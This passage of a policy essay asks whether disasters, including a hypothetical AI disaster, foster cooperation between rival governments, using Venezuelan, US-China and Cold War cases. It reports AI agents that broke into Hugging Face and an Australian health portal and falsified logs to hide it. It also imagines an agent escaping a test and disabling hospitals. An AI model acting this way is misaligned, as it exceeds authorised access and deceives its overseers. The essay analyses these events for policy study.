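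The earthquakes also came up in the American-backed talks between Rodríguez's government and part of the opposition. Diario Las Américas' *La crisis se agudiza en Venezuela a cuatro meses de los sismos* (2026) reports that the delegations agreed on 21 October to recover Venezuelan gold held in Britain and spend it on the victims. The agreement was easy to reach because neither side had the gold.

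Less than six months had passed by December 2026, which is still the short term in Kelman's sense. Chile's consulates had been open for only a few weeks, and the deportations Kast wanted could still cause a new dispute.

### Cases with and without a basis

| Parties | Basis in the previous year | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey and Armenia | Envoys' agreement, leaders' meeting | Border still closed to ordinary traffic, end of 2025 |
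| Arab governments and Assad | Strong for the Emirates, weaker for Egypt and Saudi Arabia | Syria readmitted to the Arab League, May 2023; Assad overthrown, December 2024 |
| Turkey and Assad | Defence ministers' meeting | No agreement before his fall |
| Myanmar's army and ethnic groups on the Chinese border | Truce with one group, talks with another | Truces with both, October 2025 |
| Myanmar's army and the National Unity Government | None | War continuing, early 2026 |
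| United States and Venezuela | Diplomatic relations restored | Washington still backing Rodríguez, autumn 2026 |
| Argentina and Venezuela | Some dialogue, of uncertain extent | No plan to reopen the embassy, September 2026 |
| Chile and Venezuela | None known | Chilean consulates open, October 2026 |
| Israel and Venezuela | None known | Consular channel agreed, August 2026 |

A basis was not enough. Turkey had one with both Armenia and Assad, yet it did not open the border with Armenia or make peace with Assad. It is harder to say whether a basis was necessary. Chile and Israel made progress without any known basis, but secret talks could still come to light, as they did for Greece and Turkey.

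If there were none, the threshold missed a change that mattered more than meetings, because in both cases the Venezuelan leader responsible for the hostility had gone and his successor depended on a government friendly to Chile and Israel. Kelman's definition could include such a change, but then almost any political shift before a disaster would count, and the rule would be nearly impossible to disprove. Counting Chile and Israel as exceptions is more informative, though they agreed to little, since consular offices help citizens with passports and legal papers, and governments can close them as quickly as Maduro did in 2024.

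## Would an AI disaster differ?

In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' computers. As far as anyone knows, the break-ins killed no one, so researchers have not yet seen how rival governments behave after an AI disaster. They can compare a hypothetical AI disaster with the disasters they have studied, and look at how the United States and China reacted to the smaller incidents.

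| Feature | Earthquakes of 1999 | Chernobyl | AI disaster | Mainly favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit | None | The Soviet state | Probably a company, perhaps a state | Hostility |
| Value of the cause | None | Electricity | Economic and military power | Hostility |
| Time to establish the cause | Minutes | Days for the source, years for the design faults | Possibly months | Hostility |
| Victims | Visible at once | Few at first, later deaths disputed | Possibly scattered and hard to count | Neither |
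| Recurrence | Usually after decades on the same fault | Possible in similar reactors | Possible within days | Cooperation |
| Remedy | Rescue, safer buildings | Cheap reporting, expensive upgrades | Cheap reporting, expensive slowdown | Cooperation on reporting only |

### A culprit with something to protect

Unlike an earthquake, an AI disaster would probably have a culprit, such as the company that built the system or the people who used it. Victims in a rival country would want an apology and compensation, and their government would find it hard to seem friendly until the victims got both.

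Blame might still do less damage than it did after Chernobyl. The Soviet state owned the reactor, but private companies build most advanced AI. An American president could punish a company and help its victims without admitting that the government had done anything wrong. Chinese officials might not accept this distinction, especially if the company also worked for the American armed forces.

A government may badly want to protect an AI system that caused a disaster, whereas it has no reason to protect the cause of an earthquake. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants American laboratories to keep their lead so that they can counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. A government that thinks this way would hesitate to let foreign investigators examine its best systems, even if it had nothing to be ashamed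 of. Soviet officials hid their reactors' faults mainly to avoid blame, but an American or Chinese government might also want to protect trade and military secrets.

Governments could also soften their accusations because they value the technology, as they probably did after Chernobyl. China and the United States both want their citizens to accept AI, so each might prefer to blame one careless company.

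### Slow answers and scattered victims

Seismologists locate an earthquake within minutes, but investigators can take months to establish who damaged computers. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry locked computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The US government publicly blamed North Korea seven months later. An AI system could be harder to trace if it interfered with the evidence, and leaders would have to speak to an angry public long before they knew what had happened.

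Uncertainty about who caused a disaster mostly increases hostility, because people tend to suspect a country they already distrust. But a long investigation may reduce the pressure on the victims' government to retaliate, if the public has lost interest by the time investigators name a culprit.

WannaCry's victims were also hard to see. Britain's National Audit Office estimated that hospitals had cancelled about 19,000 appointments, but the health service reported no cases of harm to patients. A patient who dies weeks after a postponed operation is less likely to appear on television than a child trapped in rubble. A disaster of this kind would therefore arouse less of the public sympathy on which Akcinaroglu and colleagues' explanation depends. It might also arouse less anger, so the low visibility of victims favours neither reconciliation nor hostility. But if an AI disaster destroyed a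 chemical plant, its victims would be as visible as those of an earthquake.

### The next disaster and the price of preventing it

A company may run thousands of copies of a faulty AI system, and its competitors may be training similar ones, so a failure in one country could happen in a rival country a few days later. This gives both governments a strong reason to exchange information even if they remain hostile, as Cuba and the United States did with hurricane data for decades.

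The prospect of repeated AI disasters could also frighten a government that expected to suffer more than its rival, for example because its country depended far more on automated power grids. Bas and McLean's argument about fighting before a disaster would then apply. But AI failures have so far been hard to predict, so leaders would seldom know when to act.

Governments could respond to an AI disaster by telling each other about dangerous failures, or by slowing development until they knew how to prevent them. Telling a rival that a certain kind of agent escapes its test environment reveals little if the report omits the technical details. A government that slowed down could lose a lead that took years to build. The nuclear treaties suggest that governments would accept a duty to report failures but resist slowing development.

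### Would a warning shot bring rivals together?

People who work on AI safety use "warning shot" for a disaster or near miss that alerts governments but leaves them time to act. Many hope that such an event would persuade rivals to cooperate. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington research centre, similarly predicts that fatal mistakes with military AI will keep happening "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants researchers to work out beforehand how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

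This hope has some historical support. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months. In both cases the danger had been known for years, but governments acted only after experiencing it.

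These successes also show the limits of a warning shot. The test ban built on negotiations that had begun in 1958. The two governments accepted measures that made an accident or a misunderstanding less likely, but they continued testing underground and built thousands more nuclear weapons.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that the COVID-19 pandemic had already tested the idea. Gain-of-function research alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous. Soares thought that if governments could not agree to ban it after a pandemic had killed millions, they were unlikely to restrain AI, which has far more money behind it.

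The pandemic was a poor warning about laboratories because scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from one. An AI disaster with an undisputed cause would be a clearer warning. Later events still support Soares in one respect. In May 2025 the Trump administration cut off American funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and paused it at home, but it acted alone, after years of accusing China, and the two countries agreed on no common rule.

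People can agree that an event happened and still disagree about what it means. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, asked in a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He doubted it would, because others at the company could say that the evidence was ambiguous and that competitors would carry on regardless. Governments could make the same two excuses, and would have even less reason to trust each other than two American companies do.

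### What a warning shot would have to change

A simple model makes the disagreement more exact. Two rival countries each decide whether to continue developing more powerful AI or to pause. If only one continues, it gains an advantage worth A, and the other loses the same amount. Each country that continues also creates a risk of disaster, which costs both countries an expected loss of L. The results for either country are:

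| | Its rival pauses | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0 | −A − L |
| It continues | A − L | −2L |

As long as A is greater than L, each country does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. If A is 15 and L is 5, both continue and each gets −10, although each would get 0 if both paused. If a warning shot doubled L to 10, both would still continue, and each would get −20. Each country would pause without waiting for the other only if L rose above 15.

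Between these points, a frightened government would want a joint pause but would still gain by cheating. A warning shot could then lead to an agreement only if each side could check that the other had stopped. The warning-shot argument therefore also requires a means of verification that is ready when the disaster happens, because negotiators who start designing one afterwards may not finish before the public loses interest.

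Countries will accept remedies that require them to give up less after a smaller scare. If a country gained an advantage of only 1 by keeping quiet about dangerous failures, an expected loss of 2 would be enough to make it report them. The model therefore predicts that moderate warning shots will produce hotlines and reporting rules long before they produce a slowdown.

The sceptics' best argument is that a disaster could also raise the advantage, A. If an AI system accidentally shut down a power grid, generals would see what such a system could do if used deliberately. After the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb programme. If an AI disaster raised the expected loss from 5 to 20 but also raised the advantage from 15 to 30, both countries would continue racing, and the race would be more dangerous than before.

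Political leaders don't know A or L, and their beliefs about who is ahead matter as much as the risk. In a panel discussion reported in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that President Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. Chan still considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

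A government that feels safely ahead in AI may talk to its rival because talking seems harmless, then refuse any agreement that would let the rival catch up. If so, a disaster that damaged the leading country's AI industry could make its government less cooperative, because its lead would seem less safe.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website lets developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reports that VOA cites.

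Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health data. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into several websites, including the Australian portal.

These events had a culprit, unreliable records and a technology that the American government wanted to protect, all of which make cooperation difficult. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the hacks in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November, asked how, if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, either government would convince the other that it was not under attack. The incidents of 2026 did not test this, because the known victims were in the United States and Australia, an American ally.

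### What the United States and China agreed

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. On the last day, the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers, while China used "AI". The passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) are otherwise almost identical, and neither mentions OpenAI or any particular incident.

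The White House document did not explain how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents it would cover, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال* (2026). The 1986 nuclear notification treaty was much more specific.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. That trigger would cover the Hugging Face breach, but Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, which might exclude it.

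Bessent described the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He said the dialogue was meant partly to prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

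Six days later, just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. At the meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Both governments evidently thought they could discuss AI accidents while fighting over AI chips.

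On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement included this, and the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained what would count as human involvement, such as whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

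The next round of the AI dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether it took place. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. But work on a memorandum about preventing accidents was slow because American officials disagreed with each other.

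### Whether the incidents led to the talks

American and Chinese officials held talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, well before the Hugging Face breach. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. The Shenzhen understanding extends that idea to other military decisions, so it is not entirely new.

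Wider relations between the United States and China were also improving. The two countries had kept a trade truce since autumn 2025, and Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, two months before the breach. If a meeting or a practical step in the previous twelve months counts as a pre-existing basis, they clearly had one. That basis would be stronger if the presidents discussed AI in Beijing.

The first AI dialogue of 2026 took place within the trade talks. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it in New York shortly before Xi's visit (Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). The September agreement was one of eight points, alongside tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a new trade council (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). Officials who were already negotiating tariffs could add AI to the agenda without arranging a separate meeting or explaining one to the public.

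Of the officials, Bessent came closest to saying that the incidents had persuaded them. Before the summit he said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48. Uncontrolled agents broke into Hugging Face, so he probably had the breach in mind, but he did not say it was the reason for the channel. When a reporter asked on 7 September about AI talks in the coming weeks, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two countries were in contact on the subject (ifeng.com's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026)).

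The content of the agreement suggests that the incidents had some influence. The 2024 understanding concerned nuclear weapons, but in September 2026 the two governments created a channel for incidents, two months after a large and embarrassing one. Technical progress could also explain the change, since agents had become capable enough to worry officials even without a breach. The incidents most likely gave negotiators a concrete topic and made it easier to justify discussing it with a rival. If so, they were a catalyst for one part of an existing rapprochement.

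They did not lead to a slowdown. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and in Shenzhen he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. Some Americans drew the opposite lesson, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. The result matches the model's prediction for a moderate warning shot, but any theory would have predicted that governments would do something that required little sacrifice after an incident that killed nobody.

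### If an AI agent shut down hospitals

Chan's example of an incident the channel should cover is an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A larger version helps separate the mechanisms. Suppose an agent built by an American company escapes from a test and disables the computers of 60 hospitals for four days. Surgeons postpone operations, ambulances take patients to distant towns, and about 200 people die as a result. The effect on relations between the United States and China depends on where those hospitals are.

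If the disaster hit only American hospitals, Americans would blame the company and their own government. Xi would presumably send condolences, but China could offer little practical help because the US government would be unlikely to let Chinese engineers into hospital networks, for much the same reason that Pakistan refused Indian helicopter crews in 2005. A president whom voters blamed for weak regulation might also accuse Chinese hackers before investigators had finished, an example of diversionary conflict.

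Congress might demand a pause, and opponents would answer that China would use it to catch up. In the model, the disaster would have raised mainly Americans' estimate of L. China would still see as much advantage in continuing alone, so a joint pause would be unlikely. The United States might still tell China how the agent had escaped, since that information could prevent a similar accident with little harm to American interests. The probable result is slightly more technical cooperation and no great change in political relations.

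A disaster that hit only Chinese hospitals would be the most dangerous version, because an accident would look like an attack. The American government would have to convince China that nobody had ordered it, and Chinese officials would know that a guilty government would say the same thing.

Some invented numbers show how much an explanation could achieve. Suppose Chinese officials begin by thinking there is a 20% chance that the attack was deliberate. They expect the Americans to call and say it was an accident in 90% of real accidents, and in 60% of deliberate attacks. After a call, the chance that it was deliberate becomes

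(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

The call reduces suspicion only slightly because an attacker would probably make it too. If no call came, the chance that the incident was an attack would rise to 50%. A hotline may reassure less than its supporters hope, but once it exists, a government that fails to use it looks guilty. That government might stay silent only because the company had not told it about the accident, which is a good reason for Triolo's domestic reporting rules.

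Evidence would be much more convincing than a phone call. If the Americans provided records that they would have after 80% of accidents but could forge after only 5% of attacks, the chance that the disaster was a deliberate attack would fall from 20% to about 1.5%. But such records might reveal how the company's best system worked, and they might be false, since the agents at Hugging Face falsified logs. If both governments had agreed beforehand on an outside body they trusted, it could examine the evidence without passing on the technical details.

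An earlier accident gives some idea of what might follow an AI disaster. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government blamed outdated maps and President Bill Clinton apologised, but many Chinese people never believed it was an accident. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and China suspended military contacts. But in November the two countries agreed on the terms for China to join the World Trade Organization. Their shared economic interest limited the damage to a few months.

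After 200 deaths in hospitals, Chinese leaders would suffer serious political damage at home if they seemed forgiving. They would probably break off some contacts, demand compensation and speed up their own AI programme to avoid depending on American restraint. War would remain unlikely, but another accident during the quarrel would be much harder to explain.

Rivals would have their best chance to cooperate if an AI agent damaged hospitals in both countries. Neither would gain a temporary advantage, each would want to know whether the agent was still active, and each might have evidence that the other lacked. American losses would also make the claim that the damage was accidental more believable.

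Chinese officials would know that a weapon can damage its owner's country, so a country's losses wouldn't prove that its own weapon wasn't responsible. In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Eight months later, the American and British governments concluded that the Russian military was responsible.

The culprit would still be American, so the Chinese public might feel that their country had suffered for American carelessness. Much would depend on how the American government responded in the first days. If it shared its findings and treated victims in both countries alike, the two governments could probably agree to report such failures quickly and to test agents before letting them near hospital systems. They might even stop using that kind of agent for a time, because neither would gain much by being the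 first to risk it again. But they would have far more reason to keep developing the systems they expect to determine which country is more powerful.
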